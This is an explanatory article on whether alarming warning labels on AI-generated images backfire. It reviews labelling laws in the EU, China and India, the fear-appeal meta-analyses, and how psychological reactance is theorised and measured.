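# Threatening warning labels on AI-generated media: reactance, discounting and the evidence from tobacco

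## The labels and the claim that threatening ones backfire

An AI label is a notice on an image, video or sound recording stating that artificial intelligence produced or altered it, or that it may deceive people. Most of the largest social media platforms have introduced such labels in recent years, and China and the European Union now require them by law. Their main purpose is to keep people from mistaking fabricated material for a record of real events. How forceful a label should be is less settled. Viewers can easily miss a small grey caption, which is a reason for stronger words and colours. The main worry about stronger labels comes from research on cigarette packets, where photographs of disease make some smokers angry and argumentative. An alarming AI label might likewise lead viewers to resist or ignore it, and so protect them less than a plain one.

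Suppose someone uses an image generator to make a realistic picture of a collapsed bridge in a real city and posts it as news, when the bridge is still standing. A platform could label the picture "AI-generated" or "Misleading" in small grey type. It could add a red sign with a warning triangle and the words "Danger: deepfake". Or it could cover the picture with a screen that stays until the viewer clicks.

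A process-based label such as "AI-generated" describes how content was made and leaves viewers to judge whether it is accurate, while a harm-based label such as "misleading" warns that the content may mislead or is false, whatever tool produced it. The distinction follows *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (2023), a framework for policymakers and platforms, which separates the goal of explaining how content was made from that of making it less likely to deceive. These goals can conflict. An AI-generated illustration of a real bridge collapse might be accurate, and a genuine photograph of a different bridge with a false caption would mislead without any AI. Leibowicz (2024), in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*, made the same point against labels that rest on a simple test of "AI or not".

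A threatening label signals danger through its words, colour, symbol or picture. The red sign does so through its words, colour and symbol. "Misleading" in grey type is harm-based but not threatening, and "AI-generated" could be made threatening with red capitals and a skull. What a label claims can therefore vary separately from how alarming it looks. An experiment that compares a grey "AI-generated" label with a red "Danger: deepfake" label changes both at once, so it cannot show which mattered.

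The screen's text can be mild, but the viewer has to act before seeing the picture. The worry about threatening labels is based on reactance, the motivation to restore a freedom that a person feels is threatened, and a screen restricts what a viewer can do in a way that a caption does not.

### What law and platforms require

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required deployers (people and organisations that use an AI system professionally) to disclose deepfakes. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and that a person would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide to the article, people must be able to perceive the disclosure no later than their first exposure to the content, without using technical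 tools or clicking anything. A notice in the end credits alone does not comply, according to the guide.

The duty to label depends partly on whether the picture could deceive, but the label only has to disclose that AI generated or manipulated it. A news site that published the bridge picture would not have to call it false. The Act also exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, which could cover many who post on social media. Drawing on the draft guidelines, Garina (2026) noted in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that platforms that merely host other people's content are generally not deployers either. Companies that build the generators have a separate duty to mark their output in machine-readable form. For systems on the market before August, that duty took effect only on 2 December 2026.

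The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives the details of label design and placement. The code is voluntary, was drafted by independent experts and was published on 10 June 2026. The Commission judged it adequate on 8 July, according to Morais Leitão's *European Commission Confirms the Code of Practice as an Appropriate Instrument* (2026). About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, and Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the signatories of the section on machine-readable marking (European Commission, 2026).

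The code offers three free icons based on the letters "AI". One adds the word "GENERATED" and another adds "MODIFIED". The icons come in black, white and half-transparent versions, and only the letters are mandatory, as the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reported. The Commission tested the icons on users in several member states. Versions with an explicit text label did significantly better on noticeability and clarity, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

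China's rules are older and in one respect stricter. The country's internet regulator released its labelling measures and a mandatory national standard in March 2025, and both took effect on 1 September 2025, as Inside Privacy (2025) reported. They require a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, the visible label serves mainly to tell the public that AI generated the content. The compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions says the lettering must be at least 5% as tall as the image's shortest side is long, so a picture 1,000 pixels high and 1,500 wide needs letters at least 50 pixels tall. The labels can still be discreet. The video platform Douyin shows them as semi-transparent text in a corner of the frame, as Xiong describes in *The Label Mandate*.

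India considered a much larger label. Its October 2025 draft rules would have required the label to cover at least 10% of the surface of visual content, or the first 10% of an audio recording's duration. The government dropped the figure, and the final rules require only that synthetic content be "clearly and prominently labelled", as Freshfields also reported. The rules took effect on 20 February 2026 and require labels that nobody can suppress or remove, according to DW.

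Tobacco law commonly fixes both how much of the packet a warning must cover and which picture it must show. China's 5% rule is the nearest equivalent here, and it governs legibility. According to a summary by the law firm Philip Lee, the EU code calls for an icon "proportionate in size" and sets no fixed minimum. None of the three jurisdictions requires an alarming word, colour or picture. A platform that put "Danger: deepfake" on the bridge picture would go well beyond all three sets of rules.

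The platforms' own labels are also mostly about process. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, examined the policies and interfaces of Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X in August 2026. All four add some labels automatically and let users label their own posts. TikTok and YouTube require creators to disclose realistic AI content. Meta's rule for Instagram covers realistic video and audio but not still images, so whoever posted the bridge picture there would not have to label it, although Instagram might detect it and add a label. TikTok displays all its labels directly, while Instagram and YouTube put some only in the post's description, one or two clicks away.

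Many fakes carry no label. In September 2026 the same researchers uploaded AI-generated files to the four platforms, which labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%). They also annotated 500 public posts, most of them from searches on subjects such as war, floods and elections. Only 33% of the deepfakes they identified on such subjects carried a platform label. The sample is small and identifying deepfakes is uncertain, but gaps of this size matter for any labelling scheme because people may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real, an effect known as implied authenticity.

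The EU's Digital Services Act gives large platforms a further reason to label deceptive synthetic media. It names "prominent markings" as one way to reduce systemic risks, though it does not strictly require them or specify their appearance. Platforms can also take stronger measures. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) examined the moderation decisions on synthetic media that platforms had reported to the EU's public database by April 2026. Of about 153 million reports, some 130 million concerned removal of content and only 1.4 million concerned labelling. The database does not capture every label, so the figures don't measure how often platforms use them, but they suggest that a platform seriously worried about the bridge picture may well delete it.

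### The argument from cigarette warnings

The case against threatening labels can be set out in four steps:

1. Graphic cigarette warnings provoke reactance.
2. Reactance weakens those warnings.
3. Threatening AI labels are like graphic cigarette warnings in the relevant ways.
4. Therefore viewers will resist or discount threatening AI labels.

Step 2 may mean only that reactance reduces a warning's effect, or it may mean that the warning ends up less effective than a milder one would have been. The weaker reading is compatible with a graphic warning being more effective overall, because the photograph that angers a smoker may also hold the smoker's attention and be remembered. The conclusion depends on the stronger reading, which is a claim about the net effect, and evidence that smokers feel angry is not enough to establish it.

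Step 3 is an analogy, and the two cases appear to differ. Cigarette warnings are meant to get smokers to give up something they do every day, while a label on the bridge picture is meant to get viewers to stop believing one item in a feed. Most viewers have little at stake in that item unless it suits their politics.

The conclusion also combines two reactions that have different causes. One viewer may read the red sign, resent it and argue against it, while another who has seen forty of them that week may have stopped looking. Steps 1 and 2 support a prediction about the resentful viewer. Viewers can also stop noticing plain labels out of habit, and research on reactance has little bearing on that problem.

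Some resistance to labels comes from the people whose work is labeled rather than from viewers. In April 2024 Meta announced a "Made with AI" label for photographs, and within months users were objecting to what they saw as a punitive mark on trivial edits, such as an extended background. Meta changed the wording to "AI Info", as Leibowicz recounts. The episode shows that even a neutral, process-based label can feel like an accusation to the person whose work carries it, but it is weak evidence about how an audience would respond to a threatening one.

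### What "backfire" can mean

People use "backfire" for at least three different results, and a hypothetical experiment helps to separate them. Researchers randomly assign 600 people to three groups of 200. One group sees the bridge picture with no label, one sees it with a plain "AI-generated" label and one sees it with the red "Danger: deepfake" sign. Everyone then rates, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that the bridge collapsed.

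Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, distrust of the media and everything else that might affect belief. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the label is the cause. If people had chosen their own version, or if a platform had put red signs only on its most convincing fakes, the comparison would mix the label's effect with differences between the people or the fakes.

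Suppose average belief is 50 without a label and 40 with the plain one. To compare this with studies that use other scales, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If the SD is 20, the plain label has lowered belief by 10/20, or 0.5 SD, a standardised effect written d = 0.5. The table shows three possible results for the threatening label.

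| Average belief with the threatening label | Compared with the plain label (40) | Compared with no label (50) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0.2 SD more belief | 0.3 SD less belief | The label works, but less well than the milder one |
| 50 | 0.5 SD more belief | No difference | The label does nothing |
| 54 | 0.7 SD more belief | 0.2 SD more belief | The label raises belief in the fake |

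At 44, a platform should prefer the plain label, but the red sign is still better than no label. At 50 the sign is no better than no label, and only at 54 does it leave viewers worse off. Researchers call a change opposite to the one a message sought a boomerang effect, and they may measure it against no message or against a milder one. All three rows show a boomerang effect when compared with the milder message, but only the last does when compared with no message. Researchers therefore need an unlabelled group to tell the rows apart.

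Sample size is another difficulty. With 200 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of at least four points between two equally effective labels in about one experiment in twenty. A gap of 0.2 standard deviations in either direction is therefore only modest evidence if it comes from a single study of that size.

A label can also change more than belief in one fake. People may discount the warning, giving the label little or no weight when they judge the content, or they may discount the content, giving the labelled item less weight. Discounting the content is right if the item is fabricated and wrong if its claim is true. When technology companies discussed their own user research at a workshop in March 2024, some participants said most of the labels they had tested did more harm than good and made people distrust accurate content, according to Leibowicz. An experiment that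 used only the bridge picture would miss that harm, since every drop in belief would count as a success.

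## Fear appeals and the conditions under which threat persuades

A threatening label is a kind of fear appeal, a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat and, usually, a way to avoid it. Other examples include anti-smoking films and leaflets that urge women to go for breast screening. Psychologists have studied such messages since the 1950s to learn when alarming people leads them to follow the advice and when it leads them to turn away, which is also the concern with AI labels. The research offers an explanation for failure other than resentment, which is that a warning can frighten people and leave them with nothing useful to do.

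### The parts of a fear appeal

*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) described a typical fear appeal as a section on the threat followed by a section on the remedy. The threat consists of severity (how bad the harm would be) and susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to the reader). The remedy consists of response efficacy (the belief that the recommended action works) and self-efficacy (the belief that one can carry it out). "Efficacy" on its own covers both beliefs.

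A writer can raise each component separately. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) quotes a message telling women that one in fourteen of them will develop breast cancer. Adding "You also run that risk!" raises susceptibility, and stressing how many women die of the disease raises severity. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) cites two messages about remedies. An HIV message raises response efficacy by stating that condoms prevent infection, and a computer-security message raises self-efficacy by telling users that they can easily lower the risk of a cyber-attack if they choose safe connections, log out and use strong passwords.

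The red "Danger: deepfake" sign on the bridge picture warns of danger but doesn't state what harm might follow, who is at risk or what to do. Viewers have to work these out from what they already believe.

### Three responses to a threat

*Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposes the extended parallel process model to explain why some fear appeals fail. The model builds on the psychologist Howard Leventhal's earlier distinction between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it.

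People first judge the threat. If the harm seems trivial or unlikely to affect them, they don't go on to consider the advice, and the message has no effect. Witte's example is radon, a gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 US health and environment officials announced that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, but few people responded, because most thought the danger slight or assumed their own homes had less radon than average.

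If the threat seems serious and personally relevant, people then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether they can do it. When a message gives no advice, they base this judgment on past experience and prior beliefs.

People who feel threatened but able to protect themselves try to reduce the danger. Witte calls this danger control, and it is the response the message is meant to produce. For example, someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen puts some on. People who feel threatened and helpless try to reduce their fear instead, which is called fear control. They may deny the risk, avoid thinking about it, or dismiss the message as exaggerated or manipulative. These responses make them feel better but don't reduce the danger. Perceived threat thus determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines whether they try to control the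 danger or their fear.

The switch comes at what Witte calls the critical point, where perceived threat begins to exceed perceived efficacy. Suppose both beliefs are measured on the same ten-point scale and someone's efficacy is 5. As threat rises from 1 to 5, they become steadily more willing to act. At 6, the danger seems more than they can handle, and further alarm adds to their denial. Someone with an efficacy of 9 would keep responding constructively until threat neared the top of the scale, while someone at 1 would give up almost immediately. A moderate warning could therefore succeed where a stronger one fails, even with the same advice and audience.

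No such common scale exists, and Witte acknowledged in 1995 that nobody had yet explored the critical point. Unless researchers measure both beliefs, they can therefore make the model fit either outcome, by saying that efficacy was high enough when a message succeeds and too low when it fails.

The model's practical implications are clearer. After the Chernobyl accident, European authorities tried to reassure the public that their own countries' reactors were safe. In a poll Witte cites, 11% of people near two French nuclear sites wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what measures would protect the public if one happened. The authorities had addressed the threat but neglected efficacy.

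### The evidence from pooled experiments

The theory can be read weakly, as predicting that a threatening message works less well if it doesn't assure people that they can do something about the threat, or strongly, as predicting that such a message backfires. The strong reading is common in practical guidance. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a page for health communicators, warns that fear appeals can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce the risk.

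Tannenbaum and colleagues tested both readings in a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many experiments, giving some more weight than others. It covered 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Every experiment compared a group that received a fear appeal with a group that received no message, a neutral one or a less frightening one, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average effect was d = 0.29 in the recommended direction (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). With the bridge experiment's standard deviation of 20 points, that would be about six points on its 100-point scale.

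Messages with an efficacy statement had an average effect of 0.43, and those without one had an average effect of 0.21, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.29. This supports the weak reading, that fear appeals work better with an efficacy statement, and contradicts the strong one, that they backfire without it, since a backfire would have put the second average below zero. Tannenbaum and colleagues also looked for backfire in every other category of message, recommended behaviour and audience they examined, and reported finding none.

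That conclusion is about averages. Results varied greatly between samples, and some samples did worse with the fear appeal. The average was also slightly below zero (−0.11) in one category, the 18 samples in which the message mentioned death and asked people to give up something that boosts their self-esteem, such as tanning. The interval ran from −0.41 to 0.18, so the true effect could be a backfire or a modest benefit.

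Where an experiment offered several comparison groups, Tannenbaum and colleagues preferred one with no message, then one with a neutral message, and used a milder fear appeal only as a last resort. Their main result is therefore better evidence that threatening messages outperform no message than that they outperform milder ones. A smaller analysis is more relevant to a platform choosing between a red sign and a grey caption. In 21 samples from experiments with at least three levels of threat, there was no detectable difference between the highest level and the middle one (d = −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24). The interval is too wide to rule out either a benefit or a harm from making a moderately threatening message more threatening.

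A newer meta-analysis by Bigsby and Albarracín covers 158 comparisons and 19,736 participants. It counts only intentions and behaviour, not attitudes, yet its average effect is almost the same, at 0.31. Messages stating that the recommended action works averaged 0.35, against 0.18 for messages without that claim. Telling people they could carry out the action made no detectable difference. However, only one of the 84 manuscripts varied this assurance (self-efficacy) independently of the claim that the action works (response efficacy), so the evidence for separating the two is weak.

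Some experimenters went further and told participants that the recommended action did not work, for example that people could catch HIV even while using a condom. The model predicts fear control in such cases, yet these 17 comparisons averaged an effect of 0.23 in the recommended direction. Bigsby and Albarracín treat that figure cautiously because it comes from so few comparisons, and suggest that researchers may have written their fear appeals more persuasively than their control messages in other respects. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that threat without efficacy backfires.

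### The case against fear appeals

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about fear appeals from far fewer studies. They included only experiments that manipulated both threat and efficacy, tested every combination of the two, and measured behaviour. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

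Peters explained the reasoning on Sciencer (2016), a site for people who design behaviour-change programmes. He argued that only experiments that also raise people's confidence in their ability to remove the threat can show whether fear works, and that earlier reviews had selected their studies too loosely. The 2013 paper recommended using threatening messages only when pilot studies show that an intervention raises efficacy.

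Five years later, the same three researchers and two colleagues broadened their criticism in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (Kok, Peters and colleagues, 2018). They called the belief in fear appeals false and argued that the approach works only under "specific, rare circumstances". The article drew seven published replies. One of them, Malouff's *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?* (2018), reduces the argument to two claims: no convincing experiment shows a fear appeal changing health behaviour without high self-efficacy, and smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting. If both were true, frightening pictures on cigarette packets should achieve little, and trials of the packets can test this directly.

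*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* summarizes a debate in which opponents hold that fear appeals trigger defensive reactions, while proponents point to their positive effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Both can be right, since Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that strong fear appeals prompt both constructive and defensive responses. Behaviour changed most when a strong threat came with a high-efficacy message, and defensive responses were greatest when it came with a low-efficacy one.

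### How the choice of studies produces the disagreement

A hypothetical vaccination experiment shows how two careful reviews can reach different conclusions. Researchers write a mild and a strong warning about a disease, and present each one with and without information on how well the vaccine works and where to get it.

| | Mild warning | Strong warning | Effect of the stronger threat |
|---|---|---|---|
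| Without efficacy information | 20% get vaccinated | 20% get vaccinated | None |
| With efficacy information | 25% get vaccinated | 40% get vaccinated | 15 points more |

Averaged over both rows, the stronger threat raises vaccination by 7.5 points. A review that pooled the rows would correctly report that threat works on average, but it wouldn't show that threat does nothing on its own. When the effect of one thing depends on the level of another, the pattern is called an interaction. Peters, Ruiter and Kok found this interaction in their six studies.

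Pooling alone cannot explain the dispute, though, because Tannenbaum and colleagues also analyzed messages without efficacy statements separately and still found a positive average effect of 0.21. Part of the remaining disagreement may come from the difference between what a message contains and what its readers believe. Someone who reads an alarming leaflet about tetanus may already know that a vaccine exists and where to get it. The leaflet counts as having no efficacy statement even though its reader has high efficacy. The extended parallel process model predicts a positive result in that case, so the average is evidence against the claim that a message must contain advice, but weaker evidence against the claim that people must feel able to act.

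The reviews also measured success differently. The strict one counted only behaviour, which is harder to change than attitudes or intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and its frightening flipchart led to no more tetanus vaccinations than a version without the fear appeal. Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed behaviour separately and did find effects, at least for messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility (interval 0.24 to 0.63).

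Strict selection tests the interaction directly, but six studies are too few to distinguish a small benefit from no effect or a small backfire. The large meta-analyses estimate averages more precisely, but they mostly compare messages with advice in some experiments to messages without it in others, and those experiments also differ in topic, audience and much else. Bigsby and Albarracín partly addressed this problem with 19 comparisons from experiments that had themselves varied efficacy information. Among people who received a strong threat, those who also received positive efficacy information did better by 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations. Some of the comparison groups had been told that the action was difficult or useless, so the figure probably overstates the benefit of adding advice to a message that has none.

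Both camps expect a threat to work better when people believe they can do something effective about it. They disagree about what happens when people lack that belief, and the evidence there points to a small benefit or none more often than to harm.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to labels, because about 80% of the comparisons in the newer meta-analysis concerned health. The eleven comparisons on the environment and society had an average effect of only 0.06, although Tannenbaum and colleagues had estimated 0.24 for the same broad category. On-screen security warnings are more like AI labels, and researchers who study them use a similar theory. As *When information security depends on font size* describes it, people protect themselves when the threat outweighs the rewards of carrying on as before, and when their confidence in the remedy outweighs the effort it takes.

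### Two labels for the bridge picture

The model's predictions are easiest to see in a pair of labels for the fabricated bridge collapse. One contains a threat and no advice:

> DANGER: DEEPFAKE. Fake disaster pictures cause real panic, and anyone can fall for them.

The other adds a feasible step:

> DANGER: DEEPFAKE. Fake disaster pictures cause panic, and anyone can fall for them. Tap to find the original source, which takes a few seconds and often exposes a fake.

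Both labels state a harm ("real panic") and include the viewer among those at risk ("anyone"). The extra sentences say that checking is easy, which should raise viewers' self-efficacy, and that it often works, which should raise response efficacy. The model's prediction depends on what viewers already believe.

| Viewer | Threat with no advice | Threat with a feasible step |
|---|---|---|
| Sees no real risk | Scrolls on | Scrolls on |
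| Feels at risk and knows how to check a picture | Checks the source | Checks the source |
| Feels at risk and thinks nobody can spot fakes any more | Denies the risk, avoids the subject or dismisses the label | Checks the source, if the advice is convincing |

The added step helps most when viewers feel both at risk and helpless. It does nothing for viewers who see no risk, and little for those who already know how to check. The step also has to work. If the tap leads nowhere, or to a page of search results that takes ten minutes to read, viewers will learn that checking is hard, and the next label may push them towards fear control.

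Unlike a leaflet about cancer, a label that identifies a fake removes much of the danger it warns about. A viewer who trusts the label only has to disregard the picture, which takes no skill. Efficacy may therefore be high even without advice, and the threat-only label could work well. The prediction of fear control better fits a viewer who worries about fakes in general, including the many that carry no label. Such a viewer might decide that no picture can be trusted, which would protect them from this fake but also lead them to discount genuine photographs.

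Comparing these two labels would test only the advice. To find out whether the threatening words help or hurt, an experiment would also need a plain "AI-generated" label with the step and one without it. These four groups would form the crossed design that Peters, Ruiter and Kok required, and an unlabelled group would be a fifth. The plain label with a link to the source could quite possibly work as well as the alarming one.

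### Fear control and reactance

A viewer who responds to the red sign with "this is scaremongering" may be showing either fear control or reactance. In fear control, the viewer dismisses the label to avoid being frightened by a threat they see no way to cope with. In reactance, the viewer dismisses it to protect their freedom to decide what to believe or share, which the label seems to restrict.

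Witte blurred the distinction between fear and reactance by listing reactance, in the sense of feeling manipulated, among the fear-control responses. The two can occur together, but either can arise alone. "You must not share this picture" restricts a freedom without frightening anyone, while a sympathetic message about an incurable disease may terrify people without telling them to do anything. Research on reactance therefore manipulates a different kind of threat. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 health studies on language that threatens people's freedom, whereas the threat in a fear appeal is the harm it describes.

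If viewers dismiss the red sign out of fear, adding a step they can take should help, because it gives them a way to cope. If they dismiss it because they feel pushed around, another instruction could make matters worse, especially one worded as "You must check the source before sharing". An offer such as "Tap to find the original source" gives much the same help and leaves the choice with the viewer. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to record not only whether people rejected the label, but also how frightened they were, whether they felt able to check the picture, and whether they felt the label left them free to make up their own minds.

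## What psychological reactance is and how it is measured

Reactance theory explains resistance to a message by the pressure it puts on people's freedom to choose, rather than by the danger it describes. The American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966, and he and Sharon Brehm extended it in their 1981 book *Psychological Reactance*. According to the theory, people believe they have a freedom, something threatens it, the threat arouses reactance, and they try to restore the freedom. Researchers need to consider this whole sequence when deciding whether a label has provoked reactance, because people get angry at messages and reject them for many other reasons.

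### The four parts of the theory

Brehm uses "freedom" to mean a belief about what one may do, feel or think. Reynolds-Tylus (2019) explains in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* that people have a freedom only if they know about it and believe they can exercise it. People therefore don't feel reactance over a choice they never thought was theirs. Few viewers of the fabricated bridge picture want to do anything about it, so the main freedom at stake is deciding for themselves whether the bridge fell. Some will also care about the freedom to share the picture.

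A threat is anything that makes a freedom harder to exercise, and an attempt to persuade can be enough. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, distinguish threatening a freedom from eliminating it, for example by a ban. They note that even a favour can be a threat if it creates pressure to return it. By this distinction, a "Misleading" caption could threaten viewers' freedom to judge the bridge picture for themselves. A screen that covers the picture also makes it harder to see, and deleting the picture eliminates the freedom to see it.

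The threat arouses reactance, a drive to get the freedom back. People can restore the freedom directly, by doing what the message discourages or refusing what it recommends. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of American students under 21 who drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21, though that comparison cannot rule out other causes. People can also restore freedom indirectly. Reynolds-Tylus lists several ways someone might respond to a message against binge drinking without taking a drink: liking the idea of drinking more, spending time with people who binge, disparaging whoever sent the message, denying that bingeing is a problem, or smoking instead.

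Only the direct route is a boomerang effect. A viewer who resents the label on the bridge picture might restore their freedom by believing the picture or sharing it, but they might instead complain that the platform is patronizing and still think the bridge is standing. Reactance therefore doesn't necessarily make the label less effective. People who try and fail to restore a freedom can also stop feeling reactance and accept the loss. People are more motivated to restore a freedom when doing so looks moderately difficult than when it looks impossible.

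### What makes reactance stronger

The theory predicts more reactance when the threatened freedom is important to the person, when nothing else would meet the same need, and when the threat covers a larger share of their freedoms. Researchers have hardly tested the last two predictions, and Rosenberg and colleagues cite one study that supports the prediction about share and another that doesn't. Importance is the most relevant of these for labels. Someone who has just posted the bridge picture as proof of government neglect gives up more by accepting the label than someone who glances at the picture in passing.

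People feel more reactance when the threat to their freedom is severe and when they notice an intent to persuade them. They are more likely to see a threat in a source that has power over them or speaks as an authority, such as a platform that can remove posts and close accounts. In a 1991 experiment on anti-drinking messages, strongly worded versions raised students' drinking more than mild ones did. Reactance can also depend on how people feel before they see a message. Controlling messages provoked the most reactance in people who felt safe and certain, and made no difference to reactance in people who felt uncertain.

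Most of this research concerns a single message, but people see labels repeatedly. Theorists have proposed two opposite effects of repetition. In a "reactive spiral", anger from one threat makes people more sensitive to the next. In a "reactance decoy", people vent their anger at an earlier message and have less left for a later one. A feed full of red warning labels could therefore make viewers angrier with each label or less angry after the first few.

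### The passing state and the lasting trait

All of this describes state reactance, a temporary response to a particular message. Trait reactance is a lasting tendency to see threats to one's freedom and react against them. Researchers usually measure it with the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, a 14-item questionnaire. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* quotes one of its items, "regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me", and cites several studies in which younger people showed more reactance than older ones.

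A person's trait reactance can determine whether a message provokes state reactance. In a 2024 study that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, a message presenting COVID-19 vaccination as mandatory caused more state reactance than one presenting it as voluntary, but only among people high in the trait. An average over all viewers could hide a similar pattern in responses to labels, with strong reactance in a few people and little or none in the rest.

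Some psychologists doubt that the trait scales measure reactance. Scores on them account for little of the variation in how people respond to controlling messages, and critics suspect they may measure only a tendency towards negative feelings. Even if the scales are valid, they measure the viewer's general disposition, so a high score is not evidence that a label provoked reactance.

### How researchers measure the state

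The Brehms believed that researchers could not measure reactance directly and had to infer it from what people did. This made the theory too easy to confirm. Reynolds-Tylus writes that researchers whose messages failed often named reactance as the cause, although the failure was their only evidence for it.

The communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed a direct measure of reactance in 2005. Participants read a message and rate how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated it made them, each from 0 ("none of this feeling") to 4 ("a great deal"). They also write down whatever went through their minds as they read. Research assistants split these notes into single thoughts, set aside feelings and anything irrelevant to the message, and classify the rest as supportive, neutral or negative. The ratings and the number of negative thoughts together make up the measure.

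Suppose a viewer of the red "Danger: deepfake" sign writes, "Who asked them? The bridge looks real to me. I need to buy milk." Assistants would probably count two negative thoughts and discard the third. A reply like "Is this claim true?" is harder to classify because it could express doubt or just interest, so some researchers let participants classify their own thoughts. Others save time by using rating items such as "The thoughts I had about this message were negative". Reynolds-Tylus notes, however, that nobody has systematically checked whether these items work as well.

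The measures of anger and negative thoughts don't mention freedom, and a message can provoke both reactions through bad grammar or a poor choice of font, as Reynolds-Tylus points out. Reactance theory applies only if people also feel pushed, so researchers ask about perceived threat separately, with items such as "The message tried to make a decision for me" and "The message threatened my freedom to choose". *Pushing reactance theory* (2025), an online experiment on advice with 955 participants, found that the order the theory predicts, perceived threat followed by reactance, fitted the data better than the alternatives.

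Other measures cover more of the process. The ten-item Salzburg State Reactance Scale adds aggressive intentions, and some researchers have recorded heart rate. A team at LMU Munich is developing a 35-item questionnaire that covers people's emotions, how they judge a restriction and whether they think they can resist it. LMU's *Measuring psychological reactance in a changing world* describes a separate 17-item scale for what people then do, and both instruments are provisional.

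### One state or two?

Dillard and Shen used two experiments, one on flossing and one on alcohol, to compare four accounts of how a threat to freedom changes attitudes. Other researchers added a fifth account in 2007.

| Model | What the threat produces |
|---|---|
| Cognitive | Counterarguments alone |
| Affective | Anger alone |
| Dual process | Both, with separate effects on attitude |
| Linear | Anger, which then leads to counterarguments |
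| Intertwined | One underlying state, with anger and counterarguments as its two signs |

The intertwined model fitted best in both of Dillard and Shen's experiments. In 2013 the communication researcher Stephen Rains compared all five models in a meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 participants, and the intertwined model again fitted best. It has since become the standard way to define and score reactance.

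Matarazzo and Diamantopoulos (2023), in *Applying reactance theory to study consumer responses to COVID restrictions*, reanalysed Rains's data and reached a more cautious conclusion. In the intertwined model, reactance is a latent variable, which researchers infer from the pattern of answers. The loadings, meaning each sign's correlation with the latent variable, were 0.52 for counterarguments and 0.62 for anger. If the two signs have nothing in common except reactance, the correlation between them should equal the product of the loadings, 0.52 × 0.62, or about 0.32. The actual correlation was 0.31, which matches the model well but is modest for two things that many researchers treat as inseparable. Many people in these studies must have been angry without arguing much, or the reverse.

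Matarazzo and Diamantopoulos then tried two models that Rains had left out. Both keep anger and counterarguments separate but let one lead to the other, and both fitted the data almost perfectly. A formal test could not distinguish one of them from the intertwined model. The near-perfect fit is limited evidence for either new model, because each uses five paths to reproduce the six correlations among four measured variables. The data could therefore contradict only one assumption, that perceived threat has no direct effect on attitude.

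They also point out that the change in attitude could be a third sign of reactance rather than a consequence of it, and no statistical test can determine which. In a study of labels, agreeing with "I reject this warning" might then be part of the reactance that is meant to explain it.

A platform's choice of reactance model affects how it would fix a label. A calmer tone should help if people reject the label because it angers them, but the label may need better evidence if they reject it because they think of counterarguments. The intertwined model doesn't distinguish these cases.

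### From forceful wording to lost persuasion

In a meta-analysis of health messages with 10,658 participants, Ma and colleagues found that forceful wording made people feel their freedom was under threat. People who felt this showed more reactance, and those with more reactance were less persuaded. Petrova (2026) reports in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* that the negative link between reactance and persuasion was consistent but relatively weak, and that results varied widely between studies. This link was about as strong in studies that measured only anger as in those that measured only negative thoughts.

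Another meta-analysis, *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), quantifies this sequence using 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. Two other papers report effect sizes for the steps that involve perceived threat. *When Visual Communication Backfires*, by Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues (2025), tested pictures in climate appeals. *Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025) tested posts about vaccination on 190 Americans who were not yet fully vaccinated against COVID-19.

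| Link | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Forceful wording and perceived threat | About 0.6 SD more | *Two Sides of the Same Quip* |
| Perceived threat and reactance | Standardised coefficients of 0.38 to 0.49 | Bünzli and colleagues |
| Forceful wording and reactance | r = 0.20, or about 0.4 SD more | *Message effects on psychological reactance* |
| Anger and persuasion | r = −0.23 | *Message effects on psychological reactance* |
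| Negative thoughts and persuasion | r = −0.18 | *Message effects on psychological reactance* |

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Anger therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in persuasion, and negative thoughts for about 3%.

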